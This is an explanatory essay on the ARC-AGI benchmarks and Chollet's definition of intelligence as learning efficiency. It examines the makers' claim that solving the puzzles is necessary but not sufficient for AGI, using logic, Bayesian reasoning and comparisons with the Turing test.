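# The claim that solving ARC-AGI is necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence

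## What the ARC-AGI benchmarks are and what their makers mean by general intelligence

ARC-AGI is a series of AI tests made up of abstract visual puzzles. People can solve the puzzles without training, but when each version came out, the AI systems of the time mostly could not. ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and AGI for artificial general intelligence, the usual name for a machine whose abilities are as broad as a person's. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first puzzles in 2019. In 2024 he and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit with Greg Kamradt as its president. According to its testing policy, the Foundation maintains the puzzles, runs a competition on them and publishes the scores of commercial models.

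The three versions so far are ARC-AGI-1 (2019), ARC-AGI-2 (2025) and ARC-AGI-3 (2026). *PotARCin* (2026), a paper on whether systems that solve the puzzles have learned reusable rules, describes ARC-AGI-1 as close to saturation, meaning that the best scores are almost too high for the test to distinguish between systems. In its September 2026 post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reported a top score of 99.9% for an OpenAI model on the newest version but declined to call the model AGI. Whether that is consistent with the test's name depends on what the puzzles contain and what their makers mean by general intelligence.

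### One puzzle

The makers call each puzzle a task. In a task, the test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, in which an unstated rule turns each input grid into its output grid. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to one more input grid whose output is hidden.

The task pictured on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* page is a gentle one. Its grids measure seven cells by seven. geometor's *004 • History*, a log of an AI model's attempt at it, records them as numbers. Below, a dot stands for an empty cell, o for light blue and X for dark blue. This is the first demonstration, with the input on the left and the output on the right:

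```
. . . . . . .        . . . . . . .
. o . . . . .        . o X . . . .
. o o . . . .        . o o . . . .
. . . . o o .   ->   . . . . o o .
. . . . . o .        . . . . X o .
. . . . . . .        . . . . . . .
. . . . . . .        . . . . . . .
```

The input holds two L-shapes of three cells each. In the output each L has gained a dark blue cell in its crook, so that it now fills a two-by-two square. From this pair alone the rule might be "add two dark cells", but the second demonstration has three L-shapes and three new cells, which rules that out. Here is the test input, with the answer that the rule gives beside it:

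```
. . . . . o o        . . . . . o o
o o . . . . o        o o . . . X o
o . . . . . .        o X . . . . .
. . . o . . .   ->   . . . o X . .
. . . o o . .        . . . o o . .
. o . . . . .        X o . . . . .
o o . . . . .        o o . . . . .
```

Now there are four L-shapes. The one at the left edge, in the second and third rows, has its gap at the lower right, and no L in either demonstration faces that way. A solver that had only learned which corner to fill for each orientation it had seen could not solve this one. A person who understands the rule as "complete the square" can fill the corner, probably without noticing that the orientation is new.

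Most tasks are harder than this. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), grids range from a single cell to thirty by thirty, with ten colours, and tasks have a little over three demonstrations on average. The test-taker chooses the answer grid's height and width as well as its contents, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. The original rules allowed three attempts at each test grid; the rules in the Foundation's code repository for the second version, *ARC AGI 2*, allow two. The score for these grid puzzles is the share of tasks solved.

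### Intelligence as efficiency of learning

Chollet made the puzzles to go with a definition of intelligence. In 2019 he objected that AI researchers kept measuring intelligence by skill at particular tasks, usually board games or video games. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, a developer can make a program that plays superb chess and does nothing else. We can reasonably infer general intelligence from a person's skill at chess, but not from a program's, because nobody is born knowing chess and the person must have learned it with abilities that would also have served for other things.

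So Chollet proposed measuring learning instead. In 2019 he defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and the tasks' generalization difficulty.

*Skill* is how well the system performs a task once it has learned it. In these puzzles, the system acquires a skill within a single task. *PotARCin* describes the demonstrations as the experience and the inferred rule as the skill.

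*Priors* are whatever a system already has that is relevant to the task. For the L-shapes, a solver needs to know that adjoining cells of one colour form a single object and that an L on its side is still an L. A program with a built-in routine for completing squares would have much stronger priors, so its success would be weaker evidence of intelligence.

*Experience* is the relevant, new information that a system takes in while learning. Repeating a demonstration adds nothing to the experience of a system that has already absorbed it. A slower learner that can still learn from the tenth repetition keeps accumulating experience, so it is rated less intelligent than a faster learner that reaches the same skill.

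*Generalization difficulty* is how much more a learner needs for the test than it needed in training. If the simplest rule that fits the demonstrations also solves the test, the difficulty is zero. It is close to zero for the L-shapes, because "complete the square" is probably the simplest rule that fits, and it works in any orientation. Chollet also counts a task as novel only if neither the system nor its developers have encountered it before, and he calls success on such tasks developer-aware generalization.

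He makes all this exact with algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Take the shortest program that solves a task well enough. Priors are the fraction of that program's information that the system already contains at the start. Experience is the further information about the program that each training step supplies, summed over the steps and divided by the program's length. Generalization difficulty is the fraction still missing when one has both the initial system and the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. Each task then contributes, in outline:

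*value of the task × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)*

Chollet weights this ratio by the probability of each course of training and averages it over the tasks. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same task. Both start with priors of 0.1, but one needs experience of 0.1 and the other 0.7. Adding priors and experience gives denominators of 0.2 and 0.8, so, other things being equal, the first system is four times as intelligent with respect to that task.

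An ARC-AGI-1 score is a count of solved puzzles, not a value of this formula. The puzzles are meant to hold priors and experience roughly constant by giving only a few demonstrations per task and requiring little outside knowledge. Chollet wrote in the same paper that he had no quantitative measure of how much generalization the puzzles required.

### From intelligence to AGI

The 2019 definition makes intelligence a matter of degree, and Chollet explicitly denies that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. Treating AGI as something a system could reach therefore requires choosing a range of tasks and a level of efficiency. The makers base both on humans. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's paper on the newest version, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can learn, as efficiently as a person does.

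That definition excludes both a machine that could eventually learn everything people learn but needed a thousand times the practice, and a machine that picked up grid puzzles as fast as any person but could learn nothing else. It does not consider how useful a system is. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, which introduces the benchmarks to the public, rejects a popular definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work. The makers regard such automation as a worthwhile goal but a bad measure of intelligence, because it goes back to counting skills.

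In his 2019 paper, Chollet distinguished degrees of generalization. Local generalization is coping with new examples of a familiar task, as when an image classifier recognises a cat it has never seen. Broad generalization is coping with unforeseen situations across a whole family of related tasks; his example is a household robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalization is coping with entirely new kinds of task in any domain, and when it covers the full range of human life, he calls it generality, or general intelligence. He designed ARC-AGI-1 to measure broad generalization, which is one level below general intelligence in his scheme.

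### Core knowledge and the absence of language

A fair comparison between people and machines needs a common starting point. Chollet took his from the theory of core knowledge in developmental psychology, associated with Elizabeth Spelke, which holds that humans are born with a small set of assumptions or acquire them very early. We expect the world to contain objects that hold together, persist, and affect each other by contact, and we expect some of them to be agents pursuing goals. We also have a sense of small numbers and of elementary geometry, such as distance, symmetry, and the difference between inside and outside. The puzzles are allowed to draw only on this knowledge. In tasks that involve counting, for instance, the quantities stay below about ten.

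Language is not on the list because people have to learn it. A puzzle in English would handicap a person who knew no English, or a machine not trained on English text, however well either could reason. The makers exclude arrows, pictures of cats and anything that resembles chess for the same reason. For *ARC-AGI-3* they also ruled out digits, letters, recognisable images such as keys or flowers, and conventions like green for "go". They describe their target as fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, which psychologists contrast with crystallized intelligence, or stored knowledge and skill.

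The design is supposed to keep what a language model has read from helping it much, though the model still has that knowledge. Chollet conceded that psychologists have not settled which assumptions are innate, so the shared starting point is an informed guess.

### Later versions, hidden tasks and harnesses

ARC-AGI-2 kept the grid format but required deeper reasoning. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), its designers favoured tasks in which several rules interact or a rule applies differently depending on context, and tried to prevent programs from succeeding by blindly searching huge numbers of candidate rules.

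ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static grids with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions or stated goal and has to discover the rules and how to win by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

The makers keep many of the tasks secret because the tasks need to be new to the systems being tested. Anyone may download the public tasks and train on them. The private set is used for the competition, and only a handful of trusted parties see it. The semi-private set lies between these two, and the Foundation uses it to test commercial models. Those models run on their owners' computers, so each test sends the tasks to an outside company. ARC Prize requires these companies to agree not to retain the data, but acknowledges that some of it may leak over time. The sizes below come from ARC Prize for ARC-AGI-1, from ARC Prize (2025) for ARC-AGI-2 and from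 *ARC-AGI-3* for the games.

| Version | Public, for training | Public, for evaluation or demonstration | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | none | 25 | 55 | 55 |

Scores on the public and semi-private games are not interchangeable, and the Foundation has given conflicting accounts of which games are harder. In its April 2026 paper, it calls the public games easier than the hidden ones, but in its current testing policy it calls them harder than the semi-private set.

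The games also require software that the grid puzzles could largely do without. In a grid puzzle, the model receives the task and returns an answer. A game lasts many turns, and software called a harness has to show the model each new screen, store information for later turns and pass the model's moves back to the game. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the harness determines which tools a model can use and what it remembers from one request to the next.

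The choice of harness can decide the result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described a game in which no leading model on the Foundation's leaderboard had solved more than the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with a harness that retained its earlier reasoning.

The ARC Prize Foundation planned to publish official scores without any harness when it launched ARC-AGI-3, because it believed a future AGI would not need task-specific help. In September it announced that it would report results under two labelled conditions. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model must choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses memory features built by the model's developer. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations so that the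 model can keep using them.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The makers' claim about their tests relies on the distinction between necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary for something if that thing cannot be the case without it, and sufficient if it guarantees that thing. Fuel is necessary for a petrol car to run, so if the tank is empty, the car won't start. But a full tank is not sufficient, because the battery may be flat. Because the engine can't run without fuel, a running engine is sufficient to establish that there is fuel in the tank.

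ARC-AGI's makers hold that any AGI must be able to solve its puzzles, but that a system could solve them without being AGI.

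## What the makers have said a pass or a fail shows

The makers have put this position in many ways since 2019, and some versions commit them to more than others. People often run together four separate claims:

- Failing ARC-AGI rules a system out as AGI.
- Passing shows that a system has some fluid intelligence.
- Passing does not show that a system is AGI.
- Scores on ARC-AGI measure progress towards AGI.

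Scores might not measure progress even if everything else on the list is true, because meeting one necessary condition may not help while another is unmet. For example, filling a petrol car's tank brings it no closer to starting if its battery is flat.

The makers have also meant different things by passing. For the 2024 competition, ARC Prize set the target at 85% of the hidden tasks. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a system beats the newest version when it needs no more actions than the human baseline, averaged over all the hidden games. Often the makers talk about "solving" ARC without giving a threshold.

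### Chollet's expectations in 2019

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet expected that a program that could solve the puzzles as well as people do could also learn a task from a handful of examples. He thought this would work for a wide range of tasks that normally take human-level fluid intelligence, because people's scores on IQ-style tests, which the puzzles resemble, predict how well they do at cognitive tasks in general. The program would also start from the same core knowledge as a person, so its range should be close to that of human cognition.

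That is much more than some fluid intelligence, and it is close to the makers' later definition of AGI. But the argument from IQ tests is weak by Chollet's own standards, because the correlation holds among people, and he used his chess example to show that such inferences do not carry over to programs. He called his claims "highly speculative" and compared them with the AI pioneer Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in computer chess would carry over to broad cognitive abilities. He was particularly worried that programs might find unintelligent shortcuts through the puzzles.

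Chollet also conceded that nobody had established the test's validity, meaning how well its scores predict performance at anything else. He proposed large studies of human test-takers and, once programs could solve the puzzles, checks on whether programs that scored well were also useful elsewhere. The claim about progress depends on such work. As for failure, he noted that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to tackle the puzzles, but he did not argue in this discussion that a general intelligence would have to be able to tackle them.

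### The launch in June 2024

In *How the cofounder of Zapier recruited me*, Kamradt recalls Knoop telling him in early 2024 that ARC-AGI was the most important unsolved problem in AI and that "its solution will change the world".

The competition opened on 11 June 2024. In the launch announcement, *ARC Prize* (2024), the makers wrote that a solution would at most unlock "the tech tree towards AGI". In strategy games, a tech tree is a chart of inventions where each one makes others possible, so even their best case was a route to AGI rather than AGI itself. But they also wanted to give the public an objective measure of "how close we are to AGI (or not)".

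Chollet was more explicit that day in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He said of a winning solution, "I don't think it's necessarily going to be in and of itself AGI". He expected it to be "a huge milestone on the way to AGI", because a system that could write a problem-solving program from two or three examples would change how people program computers. He said this six months before OpenAI's o3 model got its high score on the puzzles.

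Chollet was assuming that the solution did not exploit the test. When Patel asked whether a score of 80% within a year would mean that AI was on track for AGI, Chollet answered "Quite possibly, yes", but he wanted to know how the model had achieved the score. A developer could write hundreds of thousands of puzzles by hand, use a program to generate hundreds of millions of variations, and train a model on them. Some would overlap with the hidden tasks, and the model could score very well from memory. So for Chollet a high score was evidence of fluid intelligence only if the developer hadn't tried to anticipate the test.

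Chollet drew firmer conclusions from a fail than from a pass. Patel asked how an employer would find out that a remote programmer was really a language model, and Chollet suggested sending the programmer an ARC puzzle. He argued that a short, simple program can solve any given puzzle, so a model that could put together even simple new programs should manage the puzzles. The models of the time couldn't. By his definition of general intelligence, a system that fails because it can't put together new programs isn't AGI.

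### Knoop's interviews and the claim of a stall

In the same interview, Knoop called ARC a "singularly unique AGI eval" (an eval is a test of an AI system). Two weeks later, in Sequoia Capital's *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, he called it a strong benchmark for telling AGI from narrow AI, which can beat most tests largely by memorization. In July, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The ARC Prize*, he said it was perhaps "the only AGI benchmark that exists in the entire world".

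Taken literally, this conflicts with what Chollet said on launch day. If a test separates AGI from narrow AI, then whatever passes it is AGI. The claim that a test can detect AGI is perhaps to be expected from someone promoting a prize, but Knoop's account of what a winning entry would achieve was more modest. He told Sequoia Capital that a score of 85% would mean someone had written a program that could recombine a small stock of core knowledge to solve unfamiliar tasks exactly. He mostly valued this as a remedy for the unreliability of existing AI products. He also defended the competition's limit on computing power, because without one a program could win by generating every possible puzzle.

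The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, disagreed with the makers' view that progress towards AGI had stalled, but he accepted that "any AGI worthy of the title" would have to do better on such puzzles than the models of 2024.

ARC-AGI's makers took slow progress on the benchmark as a sign that progress towards AGI had stalled. Knoop had noticed that AI was reaching human level on most benchmarks faster and faster, while progress on ARC had slowed since 2019. By autumn 2024 ARC Prize had put "AGI progress has stalled" at the top of its home page and was calling ARC-AGI "the only formal benchmark of AGI". Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, presented it as the only benchmark that measures progress to AGI. But slow progress on ARC means slow progress towards AGI only if ARC measures everything AI still lacks. If it measures one requirement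 among several, AI could be advancing on the others.

### The post of 6 January 2025

A few weeks after o3's result, Chollet wrote on Bluesky that people didn't appreciate how simple ARC-AGI-1 was, and called it the most basic test of fluid intelligence possible. He wrote that failing it signifies a "near-total inability to adapt or problem-solve in unfamiliar situations". Passing means that a system has "non-zero fluid intelligence" and is doing more than reciting memorized skill, but it "says rather little about how intelligent your system is", or about how close it is to human intelligence.

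This post is the most compact statement of the position, and it differs greatly from Chollet's view in 2019, when he thought a human-level solver might have nearly the range of human cognition. He may simply have learned from o3, since he said in 2019 that solvers would confirm or refute his expectations, though his critics see a retreat. The post is still compatible with the "huge milestone" description from June 2024 because, as one commenter pointed out, going from no fluid intelligence to some could be a very large step.

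The post is less convincing about failure, because ARC-AGI-1 is scored as a percentage and Chollet doesn't say what score counts as failing. In June 2024 he had discussed a system by Jack Cole that scored about 35%. It retrained the model on each test puzzle as it came up, and Chollet said that such models got 1 or 2% without this step. "Near-total inability" fairly describes 1 or 2%, but is harder to apply to 35%, even though that is also well short of the competition's target.

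### Talks in 2025 and the words "necessary but not sufficient"

Kamradt (2025) made the plainest statement that failing rules out AGI. In *Measuring AGI*, a conference talk previewing ARC-AGI-3, he said that if AI can't explore the new games, form its own goals and finish faster than humans, then "we do not yet have AGI". That is stricter than the makers' definition, which only requires human efficiency, and a person of average speed would presumably fail too. He said that solving a grid puzzle shows a "non-zero level of generalization", and that beating a hundred games that neither the system nor its developer had seen would justify a claim about the system's abilities that no existing test could support, but he didn't say the claim would be that the system was AGI.

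Chollet's talks that year added little on this point. The description of the video *ARC-AGI-2 Overview With Francois Chollet* (2025) calls the second version "a compass pointing towards useful research direction". This is more modest than promising to tell the public how close AGI is, because a compass shows direction but not distance. The accompanying statement that high scores do not show AGI comes from the person who shared the video on a forum. In another talk, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet used ARC to illustrate his argument that the pursuit of ever-larger models had blurred the line between memorized skill and general intelligence.

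None of the statements by Chollet quoted so far contains the phrase "necessary but not sufficient". Sequoia Capital's essay about ARC, *The New Ideas Needed for AGI*, uses it, but to describe advances in language models and computing power. Online commenters applied it to ARC when arguing about o3, and one of them attributed the view to Chollet. In late 2025 a journalist at The Decoder wrote, in a paraphrase, that Chollet considers solving ARC a necessary step toward AGI but not AGI itself.

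The earliest use of the phrase "necessary but not sufficient" by one of the makers seems to be Kamradt's, in an interview released on 17 December 2025 as Y Combinator's *How Intelligent Is AI, Really?* (2025). According to an automated summary, Summify's *How Intelligent Is AI, Really?*, the Foundation's view is that a perfect score, even on ARC-AGI-3, is necessary but not sufficient for AGI, though it would be the most authoritative evidence yet that a system can generalize. So the wording probably comes from commentators, but the idea that passing is not enough is Chollet's, and he had stated it by June 2024.

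### Progress towards AGI and closeness to it

On its website, the ARC Prize Foundation makes the much bolder claim that ARC-AGI is "the only AI benchmark that measures our progress towards general intelligence". In 2019 Chollet called it "merely one attempt" at such a benchmark and suggested others, such as testing how quickly a program trained on one video game could learn unfamiliar variants of it.

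In *ARC-AGI-3*, from April 2026, the Foundation wrote that its official leaderboard should help the public sense "how close frontier models are to human-level general intelligence". The Foundation excludes results on the public games from that leaderboard and tries to discount gains from preparing a system specially for the test. It also runs a community leaderboard of self-reported results, but warns against reading those as evidence of progress towards AGI.

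The table sorts the main statements by the claims they support. A blank means that the statement does not address the claim.

| Statement | Failing rules out AGI | Passing shows some fluid intelligence | Passing does not show AGI | Scores measure progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet, 2019 | | yes, and perhaps much more | | not yet established |
| *ARC Prize*, June 2024 | | | implied | yes |
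| Chollet to Patel, June 2024 | implied | yes, if there are no shortcuts | yes | yes |
| Knoop's interviews, June and July 2024 | implied | yes | wording suggests the opposite | yes |
| Chollet on Bluesky, January 2025 | implied | yes | yes | doubtful |
| Kamradt, 2025 talk | yes | yes | | yes |
| Kamradt's interview, in Summify, December 2025 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *ARC-AGI-3*, April 2026 | | yes | | official scores only |

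The Bluesky post and the purpose of the leaderboard are the hardest to reconcile. Chollet wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1 is little indication of how close a system is to human intelligence, yet the makers had launched their prize on that same version partly to tell the public how close AGI was. They could answer that scores record progress without showing how much remains. If a perfect score doesn't show AGI, an unknown distance may remain beyond it. The Foundation's solution is to keep making new versions, because it considers the gap between current AI and human-level AGI a moving target. That lets it go on measuring progress, but it still doesn't show how far away AGI is.

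The best evidence that scores track progress is historical. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation points out that language models kept scoring poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for years, even as developers made them larger. Scores rose once models could reason at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3, and the same change later made AI coding tools widely useful. The Foundation counts this as predictive power, and it is a success for the test. But it is a single episode that the makers picked out afterwards, whereas in 2019 Chollet had asked for a measured statistical relationship between benchmark scores and success at a range of real-world tasks.

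## The logic of a test that can rule out AGI but cannot establish it

Both halves of the makers' position, that a fail rules out AGI and that a pass does not establish it, follow from their definition of AGI, and mostly from the word "any" in it. If H is the class of all the skills that humans can acquire, the definition makes a system an AGI if and only if this is true:

*For every skill in H, the system acquires that skill at least as efficiently as a human does.*

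Assume that working out the rule of an ARC puzzle is one of the skills in H. A system that can't do this, or needs far more experience than a person would, is not AGI, however good it is at everything else. The same reasoning applies to every skill in H, so each one gives a necessary condition for AGI.

A system that solved every puzzle the Foundation has ever made might still be unable to learn to speak Portuguese or keep bees, which are also in H. No finite set of tasks can be logically sufficient as long as H contains skills outside the set, and people keep inventing new skills.

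Scientific laws have the same form. "All copper expands when heated" is a claim about every piece of copper. One piece that shrank would refute it, but no number of expanding pieces proves it, because the next one might shrink. However, the comparison slightly overstates how strongly success on the puzzles supports a claim of general intelligence. Physicists have good reasons to expect one piece of copper to behave like another, but it is much less certain that a machine that learns grid puzzles quickly would also learn beekeeping quickly.

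### What the first half depends on

ARC Prize doesn't always include the word "any" in its definition of AGI. Its website defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans, and adds Chollet's more formal definition, which measures efficiency "over a scope of tasks". That could be read as an average. Imagine a list of 1,000 equally important skills and a system that learns 999 of them twice as efficiently as people do, but grid puzzles only half as efficiently. If AGI means matching humans on average, this system is an AGI even though it does badly on ARC, so failing ARC does not rule out AGI. ARC Prize therefore needs the stricter definition, with "any", to claim that solving ARC is necessary for AGI, though its claim that solving ARC is not sufficient holds under either definition.

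The pass mark for the newest version is an average over all the hidden games, but passing is still necessary for general intelligence. A system that matched the human baseline on every game would also match it on average, so an AGI would pass. Averaging does make a pass slightly weaker evidence of general intelligence. In a five-level game, a system can take 11 actions on the last level, where the baseline is 10, and still get full marks for the game if it is about 5% quicker than the baseline on the other four levels. So a perfect score doesn't quite show that the system was as efficient as people on every part of the test, let alone on tasks outside it.

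A poor score on ARC-AGI-3 may be partly due to the harness rather than the system being tested. The claim that failing rules out AGI therefore also assumes that an AGI would pass under the conditions of the test. The Foundation accepts this assumption. Someone less sure of it should treat a failure as strong evidence that a system is not AGI, rather than as proof.

### How much a pass should change one's mind

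A positive pregnancy test isn't sufficient for being pregnant, because the tests occasionally err, but nobody would call it uninformative. The same could be true of a pass on ARC-AGI. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells us how informative a result is. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. For a system that passes:

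*odds of AGI after the pass = odds before × (chance that an AGI passes ÷ chance that a non-AGI passes)*

The last quantity, the chance that a system which is not AGI passes anyway, is the test's false positive rate.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates for any real system. Imagine 2,000 AI systems, of which 100 are AGIs. Before the test, the probability that any one system is an AGI, called the prior, is 5%. Suppose every AGI passes. If half of the other 1,900 systems also pass, 100 of the 1,050 passing systems are AGIs. A pass therefore raises the probability that a system is an AGI to about 9.5%, so it is still very probably not one. If only one in twenty of the others passes, there are 195 passing systems, and the probability rises to about 51%. The two results differ only because of the false positive rate, which is the share of non-AGI systems that pass.

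If passing is strictly necessary for AGI, every AGI passes, and a fail lowers the probability that a system is an AGI to zero. But suppose that 100 of 2,000 systems are AGIs, that only 90% of the AGIs pass, perhaps because of a bad harness, and that 10% of the other systems pass. Then 1,720 systems fail, 10 of which are AGIs, so a fail lowers the probability from 5% to about 0.6%, which is low enough to rule out AGI for most purposes.

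| Prior | AGIs that pass | Non-AGIs that pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 50% | 9.5% | 0 |
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 51% | 0 |
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 17% | 0 |
| 20% | 100% | 5% | 83% | 0 |

The last two rows describe the same test and differ only in the prior. Two people could see the same pass and agree about the quality of the test, yet one who had thought AGI very unlikely would put its probability at 17%, while one who had half expected it would put it at 83%. Some disagreements about whether a high score means AGI may therefore come from different priors.

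Overcoming a low prior requires a very low false positive rate. For a pass to raise the probability that a system is AGI from 5% to 95%, no more than about one in 360 non-AGI systems can pass the test, even if every AGI does.

Passing several tests is stronger evidence than passing one only if some non-AGI systems pass one test and fail another. If two tests each have a false positive rate of one in twenty and their errors are independent, only one non-AGI system in 400 passes both, and passing both raises the 5% prior to about 95%. If the same non-AGI systems pass both tests, the second pass adds nothing and the probability stays at the 51% reached after the first. The three versions of ARC-AGI are probably between these extremes, since the games require exploration and the grid puzzles don't, but all three draw on the same core knowledge and avoid language.

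Bayes' rule also excludes one version of the makers' position, that failing ARC is evidence against AGI but passing it is no evidence for it. The prior has to equal the average of the probabilities after a pass and after a fail, weighted by how likely each result is. So if a fail lowers the probability of AGI, a pass must raise it. In the first row, 52.5% of systems pass, and the probability of AGI is 9.5% after a pass and zero after a fail, which averages to the prior of 5%. The rise can be tiny, though, if nearly every system passes.

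### The Turing test

The best-known test of machine intelligence has roughly the opposite logic. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with whether one could do well in an imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing considered the objection that a machine might think very differently from a person and so lose the game. He thought the objection very strong but answered that if a machine can play the game well, "we need not be troubled by this objection".

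So for Turing, passing the test shows a great deal, while failing it shows little. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, also reads him as offering a sufficient condition for intelligence, not a necessary one. "Something like a sufficient condition" is perhaps safer, because Turing avoided defining thinking. Proudfoot's *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes a 1952 broadcast in which he said that if he had to define it, he could only call it "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head".

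The Turing test and ARC differ in what a pass or a failure shows because one demands much more than the other. Imitating a person in conversation on any subject, as the Turing test requires, takes more than the ability to think, since an intelligent alien might be very bad at it. ARC's makers instead looked for an ability so basic that no general intelligence could lack it. Generally, a very demanding test gives better evidence when it is passed than when it is failed, and the reverse is true of a very basic test.

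The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports that Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti nevertheless said of Turing's test in 2020 what ARC-AGI's makers say of theirs, calling it a necessary but insufficient condition for intelligence. The entry remarks that they must have had a quite different account of the test in mind.

The usual argument against sufficiency comes from the philosopher Ned Block. In 1981 he imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of up to an hour and looks up what to type next. It would pass a Turing test of that length, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. McDermott disagrees, because such a table could be an automatically rewritten version of an intelligent program and might then deserve the same credit as the original. If Block is right, passing is not logically sufficient for intelligence,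 but it could still be sufficient given the laws of nature, since the table may be physically impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites McDermott's calculation that a table for a conversation of 50 exchanges would need far more entries than the observable universe could hold, a number over 22,000 digits long.

Turing's interrogator can ask anything, so a lookup table would have to cover every possible question, but a hidden set of 100 ARC-AGI puzzles has only about 100 answers. Anyone who obtained them could write a table that fits on a phone. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar program, made by the Foundation, that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human play. The same method would work on the hidden tasks if they weren't secret.

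### Passing as inductive evidence

Passing a test can be evidence of general intelligence without being logically sufficient for it. Moor (1976), in *An analysis of the turing test*, proposed treating success in Turing's game as inductive evidence, which makes thinking probable without proving it. In a passage quoted by Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, Moor says he believes other people think because this is part of his theory of why they act as they do, and he sees no reason why knowledge about computers couldn't arise in the same way. Such evidence can be overturned, as in Moor's example of a machine that turns out to have passed because a person was operating it by remote control. For ARC, the equivalent would be discovering that the hidden tasks had leaked.

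Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who has written extensively on Turing, rejects Moor's reading of him because it treats intelligence as an unknown property that success in the game indicates. She also cites a 1948 report in which Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept", one that depends partly on the observer. If so, success in the game can't be evidence of a fact that is independent of the observer. These objections may well be right about Turing, but they don't apply to ARC. Its makers started from a definition of intelligence, and how efficiently a system learns doesn't depend on the observer. Moor's reading may fit ARC-AGI better than it fits the Turing test.

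It also raises the question of how much evidence a given number of puzzles can provide. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, worked out an answer for conversations. Say that a system has a general capacity for sensible conversation if it would respond sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations. Nobody can try them all, so the judge picks *k* of them at random and requires sensible responses in three quarters. A system without the general capacity might pass by luck, but Shieber shows that the chance of this is less than

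*e*<sup>−*k*/16</sup>

With 100 conversations, that is about 1 in 500. With 200, the same formula gives less than 1 in 250,000.

This supports a strong conclusion from a hundred hidden tasks only if they are sampled at random from the whole space H. Shieber compares the method to throwing darts at a board that is part red and part black. If three quarters of the darts land on red, most of the board is probably red, provided that the darts could have landed anywhere. The ARC puzzles all come from one small region of H, and their makers look for tasks that are, in ARC Prize's words, "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI", rather than picking them at random. Even on the most favourable assumptions, then, solving a hundred puzzles shows only that a system is good at puzzles of this kind and wasn't just lucky.

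A system that isn't AGI can therefore pass by being lucky or by being good at ARC puzzles and little else. Adding more puzzles of the same kind makes a lucky pass less likely but doesn't help exclude narrow systems. Some real programs have been narrow in this way.

Choosing tasks that are hard for AI affects the false positive rate too. When the Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the leading models all scored below 1%, so the false positive rate among existing systems was practically zero. But this was partly because the makers had looked for tasks that such systems couldn't do, so it is a poor guide to the next generation of models. Developers can also raise the rate by training a model on generated puzzles, as Chollet warned in 2024. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model can invent the puzzles itself and train on whatever reasoning solved them. The Foundation believes that something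 like this has happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. A benchmark's false positive rate therefore depends on which systems take the test and when.

### Which reading fits ARC-AGI

The logical reading is nearly right for failures. If the puzzles belong to H and the test conditions are fair, a system that fails is by definition not AGI. Doubts about the conditions only raise the probability that it is AGI from zero to something like the 0.6% above.

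On the logical reading, a pass leaves it unproven that a system is AGI, but the makers clearly think a pass counts for more than that. Their predictions about what a solution would mean, such as Chollet's "huge milestone", are judgments about the weight of evidence, so Moor's inductive reading fits their position better as a whole. It also covers the logical claim that failure rules out AGI, as the special case in which an AGI has a 100% chance of passing.

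On this reading the two parts of the claim are consistent. The first means that an AGI is certain, or almost certain, to pass. The second means only that the false positive rate is above zero, which is a very weak claim because the rate could be one in a million or nine in ten. With the illustrative prior of 5% and a test that every AGI passes, a system that passes has a 99.998% probability of being an AGI at the lower rate and a 5.5% probability at the higher one.

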